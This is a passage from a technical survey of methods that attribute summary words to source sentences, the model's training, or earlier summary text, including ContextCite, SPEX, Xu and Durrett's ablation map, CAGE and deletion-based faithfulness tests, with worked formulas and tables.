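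One of the team's failed experiments shows how attribution can reveal something a reader might miss. They planted strings of characters in Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them, then checked whether ContextCite would identify the planted text. For an article on Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite instead picked a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarize the article without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

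ContextCite's scores can also help a model write a summary. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) uses them to pick influential sentences, which then guide the model as it summarizes a long document.

### Scoring combinations of units

A linear model can't represent two copies of a fact or two sentences that matter only together. Adding a term for the pair fixes this. If a and b are 1 when the respective sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, then

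copies: v = 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8ab

both needed: v = 0.1 + 0.8ab

These formulas reproduce all the probabilities exactly. The last term is called an interaction. A negative interaction means the units overlap, and a positive one means their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Both Shapley values were 0.4 in each case, but the interactions have opposite signs.

Scoring combinations of units is difficult because there are so many. A source of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets. Before 2025, methods that scored every combination could handle only about 20 units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It chooses which units to hide using an error-correcting code, a type of code used to recover messages from noisy signals. An important combination produces a recognisable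 pattern in the model's outputs, which a decoder uses to identify the units in that combination.

On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score units separately. In one of its examples, the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative.

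SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units, too many for most uses. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination of units matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning model that learns such patterns well, to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. It then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tasks. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses, and LASSO stopped improving with more runs.

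Neither study tested summaries. The closest task was answering questions from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as the units removed. The questions were written to require facts from more than one place. A one-sentence news summary may depend on fewer combinations of source sentences, so the gain over ContextCite could be smaller.

Butler and colleagues also concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores. Colouring a sentence can show that it matters, but not that another sentence would have done just as well. For summaries, a display might link the two sentences and label them as alternatives, which would be more informative than colouring them equally.

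### Getting by with fewer runs

*AttriBoT* (2024) keeps leave-one-out but reduces the computation it needs. It tests groups of units before single ones, much as MExGen does, and reuses stored calculations for text that hasn't changed. It can also run the tests on a smaller model and use the results to estimate the scores for the model that wrote the text. The smaller the model used for the tests, the less its scores agree with those of the original model.

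Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a way to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with the length of the source. Their method turns down the attention to each token gradually instead of deleting it. From gradients, and from how these change in random directions, it estimates what would happen if a token were switched off completely. It then tests the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates directly. For an error of about ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to

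√log(1/ε) / ε

The guarantee depends on a stability condition, roughly that the output changes smoothly as the program reduces the influence of tokens. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and the team tested it only on a small retrieval task with a one-billion-parameter model. It estimates leave-one-out scores faster than computing them directly, but it would still give zero to each of two copies of a fact.

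*MaxShapley* (2025), designed for search engines that write answers from several web pages, needs fewer runs because it measures how well each page supports the answer, not how much the page influenced it. A judge model splits the answer into key points and rates each page's support for each one. The program then calculates Shapley values from the ratings without generating more answers, which avoids the unstable results that come from having a judge rate many altered answers.

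Rezaee and colleagues move the computation to a training stage. They train one network on a model's prompts and responses to judge which sentences belong together, then use it to train a second network that picks the influential prompt sentences in a single pass. Explaining a new response takes no calls to the original model. But the second network relies on patterns from other texts and doesn't test how removing a sentence from the prompt changes the response, so the researchers describe the result as observational, not causal.

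### What a long document costs

The table estimates how many model runs are needed to score sentences with the settings described above, excluding the initial run that produces the summary. The L-SHAP figures assume that the program stores and reuses each result.

| Method | Article of 32 sentences | Report of 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 32 |
| Leave-one-out | 32 | 500 |
| L-SHAP | about 270 | about 4,500 |
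| C-LIME | 320 | 5,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 320–1,280 | about 9,000–36,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 4.3 billion | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

If the report's sentences average 25 words, it has about 16,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, leave-one-out would cost about $8, C-LIME about $80 and ProxySPEX at least $140. ContextCite would cost about 26 cents, because each version contains only half the report.

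C-LIME needs far fewer runs if it scores large units first and then splits only some of them. For a report with 50 paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring the paragraphs takes 500 runs. Splitting the three highest-scoring paragraphs into sentences leaves 47 paragraphs and 30 sentences, which take another 770 runs. Splitting three of those sentences into four phrases each leaves 86 units, which take 860 more. The total is 2,130 runs, or about $34, and the results include scores for some phrases. Scoring all 2,000 phrases directly would take 20,000 runs.

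Models that return only text need more computation, because each run has to write a new summary as well as read the source. With Log Prob, the model only has to score the existing summary. ContextCite can also use the same 32 runs for every statement in the summary, which helps when a reader clicks on several statements in turn. The runs are independent, so a program can do them all at the same time, and it can wait to start them until a reader asks for an explanation.

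## Source text, training and earlier summary words as rival influences on each word

Suppose a program measures how much each sentence of the bridge item affected the word "in" in "A cracked bridge in Harwick". Few other words fit there, so removing any one sentence hardly matters, and the four scores might be 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.00. A display that gives its strongest colour to the highest score will highlight sentence 2 in bright yellow. Although the scores are correct, a reader would conclude that the word came from the sentence about the cracks.

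The word after "A cracked bridge" came mainly from the model's training and the summary's earlier words, rather than from the source text. In training, the model learned how English sentences and news summaries usually continue, and "A cracked bridge" left few options open. Training, earlier words and source all affect every word, in proportions that vary from word to word. A map of the source shows how the source's influence is divided among its sentences, but not how large that influence was.

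### Running the summarizer without its source

Jiacheng Xu and Greg Durrett measured the size of the source's influence by taking the source away. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, they compared three predictions for each word of a summary:

- The base model is BART after its pretraining on general text, before anyone trained it to summarize. It receives only the prefix.
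- The summarizer without a source is BART after fine-tuning, the further training on pairs of articles and summaries. It also receives only the prefix.
- The full summarizer is the same fine-tuned model with the prefix and the whole article.

The prefix always comes from the full summarizer's own summary, so the comparison needs no human-written reference. If the base model makes nearly the same prediction as the full summarizer, general knowledge of language and the prefix were enough to produce the word. If only the fine-tuned model matches the full summarizer without seeing the article, the knowledge probably came from the training summaries. If neither model matches it, the word needed the source.

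To measure how far apart two predictions are, Xu and Durrett use the L1 distance, which adds up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary:

D(P, Q) = Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions that have no words in common. The example below uses invented numbers to calculate it for the word after "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut until", and counts all the rarer words as one.

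| Next word | Full summarizer | Base model, no source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| spring | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| further | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The distance is 1.50. Without the article, the base model would most likely continue with "until further notice".

Each token (a word or part of a word) is a point on a map whose axes are the full summarizer's distance from the base model and its distance from the summarizer without a source. Xu and Durrett divided the map into regions by eye and report that the exact borders matter little, since many points lie in the corners or along the sides. The shares below are for BART's summaries of XSum articles.

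| Region | Distance from base model | Distance from summarizer without source | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-dependent | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Language-model-like | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Traced to pretraining | below 0.5 | above 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Traced to fine-tuning | above 1.5 | below 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Gaps between regions | – | – | about 8% |

Highlighting the source text explains very little about roughly one summary word in six, because the model produces these words much as a language model would without the source. Half of them are prepositions and determiners such as "the". Another 13.5% are nouns that follow almost automatically from the previous word, like "Nations" after "United".

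In a summary of an article about the election for mayor of London, the article influenced some words much more than others. After "David", the base model, which did not see the article, gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01, while the full summarizer gave it 0.99. The probability of "mayoral" rose from 0.01 to 0.56 with the article, although the summarizer wasn't simply copying the word from any one place in it. After "Sadiq", both models gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99.

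The article did influence the name Sadiq Khan. When Xu and Durrett masked "Khan" in the source, the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq" fell from 0.97 to 0.38. Once "Sadiq" was in the prefix, the model produced "Khan" from general knowledge. The map treats the prefix as given, so it can't show the article's earlier effect on "Sadiq".

Xu and Durrett discuss other weak points in the comparison. If a model makes the same prediction without the source, the source wasn't necessary, but the full summarizer may still have used it. The summarizer also wasn't trained to work without a source. As a check, they trained another copy of BART to write summaries from an empty source, and its first choice matched that of the summarizer run without a source in 55% of cases. They consider this fairly high, since two models predicting the content of an unseen article will differ. Still, the second axis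 depends a good deal on the choice of no-source model.

### Traces of the training data

The two small regions contain words to which one no-source model assigns a suspiciously high probability while the other does not. In a CNN/DailyMail summary beginning "Danny Welbeck was named man of the", the base model gave "match" a probability of 0.99, while the fine-tuned summarizer, run without a source, gave 0.99 to "year". "Man of the match" is a common phrase, but the base model gave an equally high probability to "Jenner" after "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", where the fine-tuned model predicted the start of "Minogue".

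Xu and Durrett suspected that BART's pretraining data included some of the test articles or their summaries. They searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages used to train several language models of the time, and found matches for 4.46% of the CNN/DailyMail test examples and 3.31% of the validation examples. Over 90% of the matches they flagged contained large chunks of the reference summary. They couldn't verify exactly what was in BART's pretraining data, so the search makes memorization likely but doesn't prove it for any given word.

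In the Welbeck example, the article also calls Welbeck "England's man of the match", so a source map would reasonably highlight that phrase. Either of two causes was therefore enough to produce the summary word, and neither the source map nor the comparison between models can determine which one the full summarizer relied on.

The words in the region traced to fine-tuning reflect the house style of the training summaries more than the source article. About 0.5% of XSum's training summaries begin with "In our series of letters from African journalists", and BART learned to reproduce this phrase. It also learned the BBC's way of writing sums of money.

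### Showing and hiding the highlighted words

For the source-dependent words, it makes sense to ask which part of the source mattered. Xu and Durrett compared four attribution methods on XSum: occlusion (their name for leave-one-out), attention averaged over the last layer's heads, gradient × input, and integrated gradients. They added two controls, text picked at random and text from the start of the article.

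They tested each ranking in four ways: showing the model only the top-ranked words, showing it only the top-ranked sentences, masking the top-ranked words in the full article, and removing the top-ranked sentences from the full article. When a ranked token was part of a longer word, they also showed or masked its neighbours, because a model can easily guess "Burberry" if "Bur" is masked but "berry" is not.

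The outcome measure was the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the word the summarizer had originally written. It averaged 4.61 with no source and 0.92 with the full source, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.01 and 0.40. The table shows the change from these starting points, averaged over budgets of 1 to 16 words or 1 to 4 sentences. Higher numbers are better in every column.

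| Method | Show words | Mask words | Show sentences | Remove sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Start of article | 0.79 | 0.13 | 2.63 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 1.27 | 1.12 | 3.19 | 1.28 |
| Attention | 1.47 | 1.24 | 3.12 | 1.14 |
| Gradient × input | 1.58 | 1.24 | 3.19 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients | **1.75** | **1.39** | **3.26** | **1.30** |

Integrated gradients did best throughout. Occlusion came last of the four methods on words, which is surprising because the test itself hides text. With a budget of 16 words, masking the words selected by occlusion raised the loss to 2.98, compared with 2.89 for random words.

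The summary word "Cameron" suggests that occlusion can miss an influential source word when the article contains other clues. Giving the model only the source word "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but masking "minister" in the full article left it at 0.99, evidently because other words also indicated who was speaking. Occlusion would therefore score "minister" at zero, just as it does either of two sentences that state the same fact.

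The choice of method mattered much less for whole sentences. Occlusion even came first when one sentence was removed and when the model was given the top three or four, so a display that colours sentences would have lost little by using it. Xu and Durrett also cut the running time of word-level occlusion by 97% by first running the summarizer on each sentence alone, then masking words only in the most useful sentences. This lost no accuracy in the test that showed words to the model, but it can't handle summary words that depend on several sentences at once.

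### Words that need two sentences

Running the summarizer on one source sentence at a time also showed that a single sentence was often enough to predict a summary word. On CNN/DailyMail, three quarters of the words had a probability of 0.95 or more given at least one sentence alone. On XSum, where summaries reword more freely, half of the words reached at least 0.96 in the same way.

Xu and Durrett then took the words that no single sentence could produce and tried every pair of sentences. In 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum, some pair gave the word a probability at least 0.5 higher than any single sentence did. They don't make clear whether these are percentages of all words or only of the words tested with pairs. The second seems more likely, because otherwise pairs would have to account for two thirds of the CNN/DailyMail words that fell short of a probability of 0.95.

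One XSum article was about a downhill cyclist named Atherton. The summary said that she had won the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup, although the model had not seen "UCI" in the article. The model gave "UCI" a probability of 0.09 when it saw only a sentence that called her the world champion, 0.16 when it saw only one that listed her Australian and French rivals, and 0.71 when it saw both. It seems to have inferred an international event from the two sentences and taken the name of the organiser from training. A source map can point to both sentences even though neither contains "UCI".

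In another article, the rider Charlotte Dujardin announced that her horse Valegro would retire after the Rio Olympics. BART wrote instead that Dujardin herself would retire. No single sentence gave the word BART generated a probability above 0.01, but a sentence about Dujardin's medals and one about the horse's last Olympics together gave it 0.63. The pair led directly to the mistake because the model merged the rider and the horse. Colouring the two sentences separately would make them look like ordinary evidence.

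Most of the pairs were less interesting. They involved words at the start of a summary, where its topic was not yet settled, and the second sentence changed the topic without adding a fact.

Later work on matching summaries to their sources confirms that summaries often combine facts. In the test data of *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024), each summary sentence matched 2.7 source statements on average, which formed about 1.6 groups of paraphrases. A typical sentence there therefore merged different facts and also matched several source statements of the same fact. These counts come from comparing texts, so they can't show which statements a particular summarizer used.

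### What newer models add

BART is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have redrawn the full map for a current model. Its shares are best treated as history. Several later experiments repeat pieces of the comparison, and the closest comes from Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAO*, who used it to train a summarizer. They had Qwen2.5-7B summarize CNN/DailyMail articles, masked half of the source tokens at random, and computed the probability of each summary token again with the prefix fixed. If d is the resulting change in log-probability, the token's dependence on the source is

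I = exp(d) − d − 1

For a token whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.06, d is −2.30 and I is 1.40. A token whose probability doesn't change scores 0. A tenfold rise would score 6.70, unless the method's limit on d lowers the score. The measure therefore also picks out words that the source made less likely.

During training, the model learned only from the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. It then reached 0.946 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 0.903 for the same model trained on all tokens and 0.820 before this training. Concentrating on source-dependent words seems to help, but Li and colleagues used the same evaluation program to train and to judge the models. They also chose the 40% themselves, so it isn't an estimate of how many words need the source.

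*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the immediately preceding text a model needs to predict the next token confidently. For 75% to 80% of the tokens tested, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. This is compatible with the finding that 69.6% of XSum words needed the source, because the paper tested ordinary documents, where the preceding 96 tokens have already introduced the topic. In a one-sentence summary, the prefix may be only three words long. The paper also included only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, which favours easy ones.

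An early word can still strongly influence a much later one. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removed one earlier word at a time from reasoning that Qwen-3.5-4B had generated. Most removals changed the next prediction little, but a few changed it sharply, and some of those words were far back. A summary's opening words could similarly affect its last ones, although the experiment didn't include summaries.

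In long summaries, the model's own earlier words may gain influence relative to the source. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked models for summaries of up to 30% of the source's length and split each into fifths. With sources of 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's average support score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral-7B mostly avoided the decline. Scores for human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries dipped in the middle but recovered, so the decline isn't just a result of how summaries end. Most of the models, though not Mistral-7B, put more attention on what they had already written as the output grew.

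This pattern fits the idea that a summarizer drifts from its source as it writes, but it is a correlation over a few models, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of influence. *Lookback Lens* (2024) used the same idea to detect unsupported text, based on the ratio of attention on the source to attention on generated words. The detector did well in the paper's own tests, including on summaries. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) later compared it with other methods, and it had the lowest scores and seemed to do poorly on long sources.

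Knowledge from training is harder to isolate, because it can't be removed from a model the way a source can be removed from the input. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each word's probability among seven origins, including the source, the user's question, the earlier output and the feed-forward blocks, the layers where earlier studies locate stored knowledge. It measures the word's probability before and after each component of the model and credits the component with the difference. If an attention block with one head raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.35, and 60% of its attention is on the source, the source gets 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The seven parts add up exactly to the final probability, but splitting an attention block's credit this way assumes that attention weights show how much each origin contributed.

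The parts helped detect unsupported text, but what they indicated varied by model. The strongest signal was the source's contribution to nouns in Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and its contribution to prepositions in Llama-3-8B. When the network's final rescaling step contributed heavily to numerals, the text was more likely to be unsupported in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but less likely in the 13-billion-parameter version. A display therefore can't use one rule for all models, such as marking every word with a small source share as doubtful.

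When a source contradicts a model's stored knowledge, some studies find that models rely too much on memory and others that they mostly follow the source, according to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025). The form of the text seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that models almost always repeated a false answer when a whole coherent paragraph supported it. A news article is similarly coherent, so a summarizer will probably follow it in most cases, even when it is wrong.

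Data on errors in summaries agree with this. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 unsupported statements from model summaries. Among the better models, 83% of the errors came from mishandling the source and 17% from adding an outside fact. In their 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues observed that human writers often added background knowledge, especially when explaining research papers to the public, while models stayed closer to the source. This is encouraging for tracing errors, since most mistakes should stem from a passage that a good attribution method could find.

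Famous texts are a likely exception, because their contents may have appeared many times in a model's training data. *Attention Flows* (2026) provides a design for examining this, in which nine models, including Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout, summarized novels once with the full text and once with only the title and author. A plot detail that appears in both summaries could have come from training even when the model had the full text, so a highlight on the matching passage would need further evidence that the passage drove the detail.

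### The Attribution Contract

Since the prefix influences nearly every word, an attribution method has to include it, exclude it or hold it fixed. Xu and Durrett recommended scoring the source alone, because recent words are always relevant and obscure the influence of the rest. Software often applies one of these options without showing the user which. Nguyen argues that scores have no definite meaning unless the choice is stated, and proposes an Attribution Contract of five things for researchers to specify before computing any scores.

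| Element | What it specifies | A contract for "until summer" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | Log-probability of the phrase |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut" and the phrase itself |
| Output | The text to explain | "until summer" |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The four source sentences |

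Some newer language models, such as diffusion models, don't write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with masked or noisy text and refines all of it in stages, so it has no prefix of earlier summary words in the usual sense. An analyst could therefore ask which stage determined a word, as well as which part of the source did.

The explanation for a generated word depends on which tokens can receive credit. For example, a model might translate "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because an adjective is likely after those words. If the French prefix stays fixed and only the English sentence can receive credit, the credit concentrates on "black". Both maps are correct, but the second shows only how the English words influence "noir" given the French prefix.

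In Nguyen's main example of a wrong reading, an analyst finds a hallucinated fact in a summary and runs an attribution method on the whole input, meaning the source followed by the summary written so far. Most of the score falls on the preceding summary words and little on the source, so the analyst concludes that the model made up the fact from its own text and that the source played no role. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores show which tokens helped to predict the next one. To find which source passage led to the hallucination, the analyst must hold the summary prefix fixed and assign scores only to the source.

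The mistake matters in practice because a developer would choose a different repair depending on which map they relied on. They would change how the model generates text if "until summer" came from the model's habits of phrasing, but would look at how it handles reported opinions if the phrase came from the shop owners in sentence 3.

Nguyen measured the effect by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model whose scores did not add up properly, as it answered 120 short questions. When all tokens were eligible for a score, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute score. The question received 25%, the system prompt (the general instructions before the question) 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Much of that 36% went to the marker that opens the text, which tends to receive credit although it has no content.

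Holding the prefix fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without the prefix fixed had a correlation of 0.63, and on average they shared only about half of their top five tokens. So the analyst has to run the method again with the prefix fixed, rather than compute a map over all the tokens and then hide the prefix.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to summaries. The questions were one line long and the answers had at most 16 tokens, while a summarizer may read thousands of source tokens and write hundreds. A longer source can receive more attribution in total because it has more tokens, but so can a longer prefix, so it is hard to predict which way the percentages would shift. The study also used only one attribution method.

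The contract also determines what counts as a fair test. According to Nguyen, a deletion test should change only the eligible features, keep the fixed ones in place, and measure the score specified in the contract. If the contract is about the original summary, the tester must recompute that summary's probability and not let the model write a new one. These tests are needed even when an attribution passes a mathematical check such as completeness. On OLMoE, the completeness gap had a correlation of only −0.26 with performance in deletion tests. In insertion tests, which reveal the top-ranked tokens first, the correlation was −0.22, and the rankings beat random ones for 78% of words.

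Fixing the prefix can hide the source's influence on later words. In "Sadiq Khan", for example, once "Sadiq" is fixed, the source has almost no influence on "Khan", so the map for "Khan" is faint or mostly noise. Nguyen acknowledges that scores computed this way add up to the source's contribution given the prefix, not to its total effect. Explaining the full name as one phrase helps. Masking "Khan" in the article lowers the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38, a log-probability drop of about 0.94, and the phrase's score includes that drop. But the analyst must know where the phrase begins, and the word that determined the summary's direction may be a whole sentence earlier.

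### Passing credit through earlier summary words

CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) tracks influence that reaches a word through the model's earlier output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) scores every earlier token, in the prompt or the output, for each generated word, using any ordinary attribution method. It then treats the scores as links in a graph and passes the credit given to earlier output back to the prompt.

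This example uses the words "shut", "until" and "summer". To keep it short, it counts only sentences 1 and 3 of the bridge item as sources and leaves out the rest of the prefix. All the direct scores are invented.

| Word to explain | Sentence 1 | Sentence 3 | "shut" | "until" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| until | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | – |
| summer | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

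CAGE first replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum:

Aᵢⱼ = max(Tᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(Tᵢₖ, 0)

Here Tᵢⱼ is the direct score of token j for word i. The −0.3 becomes 0, and the positive scores in each row already add up to 1, so nothing else changes. The program then works forward through the summary:

- "Shut" has no earlier words to pass credit through. Sentence 1 keeps 0.8 and sentence 3 keeps 0.2.
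- "Until" gives 0.6 of its credit to "shut", which passes it on in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2. Sentence 1 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78, and sentence 3 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22.
- "Summer" gives 0.1 to "shut" and 0.4 to "until". Sentence 1 gets 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.392. Sentence 3 gets 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.608.

The source shares for each word add up to 1. In matrix form, with I as the identity matrix, the whole calculation is

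Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term contains the direct links, the second contains paths through one earlier word, and so on. The series ends because no word can influence an earlier one.

For "summer", sentence 1 started with a negative score and finished with 39% of the credit. In one sense this is reasonable, because the vote in sentence 1 is why the summary mentions a closure and an end date, and without "shut until" there would have been no place for "summer". But if the prefix stays fixed, removing sentence 1 makes "summer" more likely. The CAGE score reflects that sentence 1 led the model to give a date, but it leaves out that the sentence made "summer" less likely, which someone tracing the error would also want to know.

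Walker and Ewetz discard negative influence because keeping it made signs flip from step to step, values grow very large, and important prompt sentences lose credit through cancellation. To test this choice, they compared three versions on 100 examples with Qwen-3-8B, using single-sentence removal as the base method. They deleted the top-ranked sentences one at a time and measured the area under the curve of output probability, where lower is better.

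| Version | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Negative scores kept, no rescaling | 0.214 |
| Negative scores set to zero, no rescaling | 0.212 |
| Negative scores set to zero, rows rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.186 |

Almost all of the gain came from rescaling the rows. Dropping negative scores did little by itself, but this form of rescaling needs non-negative numbers. With a different base method, attention multiplied by integrated gradients, the version without rescaling was slightly better than the full one (0.346 against 0.351). The main reason to ignore negative influence is therefore convenience. A stable method that keeps negative scores would be useful, and Walker and Ewetz suggest it as future work.

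The main experiments tested CAGE with five base methods and four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were multi-step mathematics problems, questions that require combining facts, and listing some of the facts in the prompt. The baseline was the usual practice of adding up the direct scores and ignoring any influence that passes through earlier output. CAGE did better in all 120 deletion comparisons, by averages of 11% to 16% depending on the set of tests. The improvement was often tiny where the base method was already good.

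Coverage, a second measure for the mathematics problems, is the share of necessary prompt sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal split of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons and improved coverage by 40% on average. With sentence removal on Qwen-3-4B, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. The measure assumes that the model relied about equally on every sentence a correct solution needs, so it partly rewards explanations that match how a person would solve the problem.

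In one listing example that resembles summarization, the model had already listed fact 2 and went on to list facts 3 and 5. Adding up direct scores attributed the later sentences only to facts 3 and 5. CAGE also attributed them to fact 2, plausibly because the model had to keep track of what it had listed to avoid listing it again. The second sentence of a news summary depends on the first in the same way, but Walker and Ewetz did not test summaries.

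*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in a similar way for models that reason about images. It also gives each intermediate token a score that grows with both the influence the token receives and the influence it passes on. In a summary, such a score might show that an error entered through the word "until".

When CAGE scores whole sentences, it returns the same map as its base method for a one-sentence summary, like those in XSum, because there is no earlier output sentence for credit to pass through. To follow the path from sentence 1 through "until" to "summer", it has to score individual summary words, which requires a separate attribution for each word.

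## Tests of whether highlighted text really mattered

Comparisons between scoring methods usually rest on tests that remove or keep parts of the source. A bad test can put a bad method on top, so the tests need checking too. The two most common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If r is the highlighted part of the source x, and y is the output to explain, they are

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

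sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

*ERASER* (2019) adapts these definitions from earlier work and tests models on seven collections of texts in which people marked the passages that justify an answer. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output becomes unlikely without the highlighted text. A sufficiency value near zero is good because it means the highlighted text alone supports the output about as well as the whole source does.

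A sentence can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a display highlights one sentence in each of two articles:

| Article | Full source | Without the sentence | Sentence alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sentence states the same fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (fails) | 0 (passes) |
| The summary needs this sentence and another | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 (passes) | 0.8 (fails) |

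Highlighting both relevant sentences would pass both tests in either article. In a real case of the first kind, the source word "minister" alone made "Cameron" very likely, but masking it in the full article changed nothing.

A highlight that covers the whole source also passes both tests, so a tester has to limit its length. *ERASER* averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and compares them with random rankings. On questions about clinical trials, attention scores matched the passages people had marked far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the highest attention scores made no real difference to the classifier's predictions (comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random scores). The classifier was poor at this task, so it may not have relied much on any part of the text.

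### Scoring the old summary or writing a new one

Both formulas, like ContextCite, keep the original output y and recompute its probability given the changed source. The alternative is to have the model write a new text from the changed source and check whether it still contains the same statement. Nguyen points out that this alternative tests something different.

Either approach can mislead. If a tester removes sentence 3 of the bridge item and re-scores "summer", the model still receives the prefix "A cracked bridge in Harwick will stay shut until", even if it would now have started the summary differently. Generating a new summary avoids this problem, but the new summary might leave out the end date because it mentions the traffic instead. When the program picks words at random from the model's distribution, the date might disappear even if the source is unchanged. A tester should therefore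 first generate several summaries from the original source to see how often that happens.

### An entailment test on biographies

Rezaee and colleagues used both approaches to evaluate ESCI, their method for finding influential prompt sentences without running the original model again. Their first network gives each pair of prompt and response an "energy", which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. The second network learns to select prompt sentences by minimising

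energy(selected, target) − energy(rest, target) + penalty for selecting many

Here the target is the output sentence to explain. Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the original model. LIME, the sampling method described earlier, needed 1,000 queries for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts.

For the main test, Rezaee and colleagues split tables of biographical facts into short sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a biography from them. This resembles summarization, except that the source is a list of separate facts. They then had the model write one text from the selected sentences and another from the rest:

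gap = F(text from selected sentences) − F(text from the rest)

F measures whether the new text still supports the target sentence. A model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one text implies another, provides raw scores z for entailment and contradiction:

F = exp(z_entail) / [exp(z_entail) + exp(z_contradict)]

Rezaee and colleagues call the second term of the gap "comprehensiveness". It measures how much of the target survives, so low values are good, unlike in *ERASER*, where high comprehensiveness is good.

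They also calculated the gap with two other versions of F, one based on embedding similarity and one on the re-scored log-likelihood of the original sentence. These are the gaps for Llama:

| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, comparing new texts | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
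| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI's entailment gap is the difference between the target sentence's score with only the selected facts (0.620) and its score without them (0.512), so the sentence scored almost as well without them. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the high score without the facts to the model's own knowledge. The formula for F may also raise that score, because it ignores the entailment model's "neutral" verdict. If a new biography never mentions a birthplace, the verdict on a sentence about the birthplace might be 2% entailment, 96% neutral and 2% contradiction. F would then be 0.5, even though the biography doesn't contain the claim.

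The number of selected sentences also affects the gap. A random half of the prompt has an expected gap of zero, because the two halves are interchangeable. A small random selection usually has a negative gap, because most of the facts are in the remaining sentences. The random baseline was deliberately sparse, so part of its −0.244 gap comes from how few sentences it selected. A random selection of the same size as ESCI's would be a fairer control.

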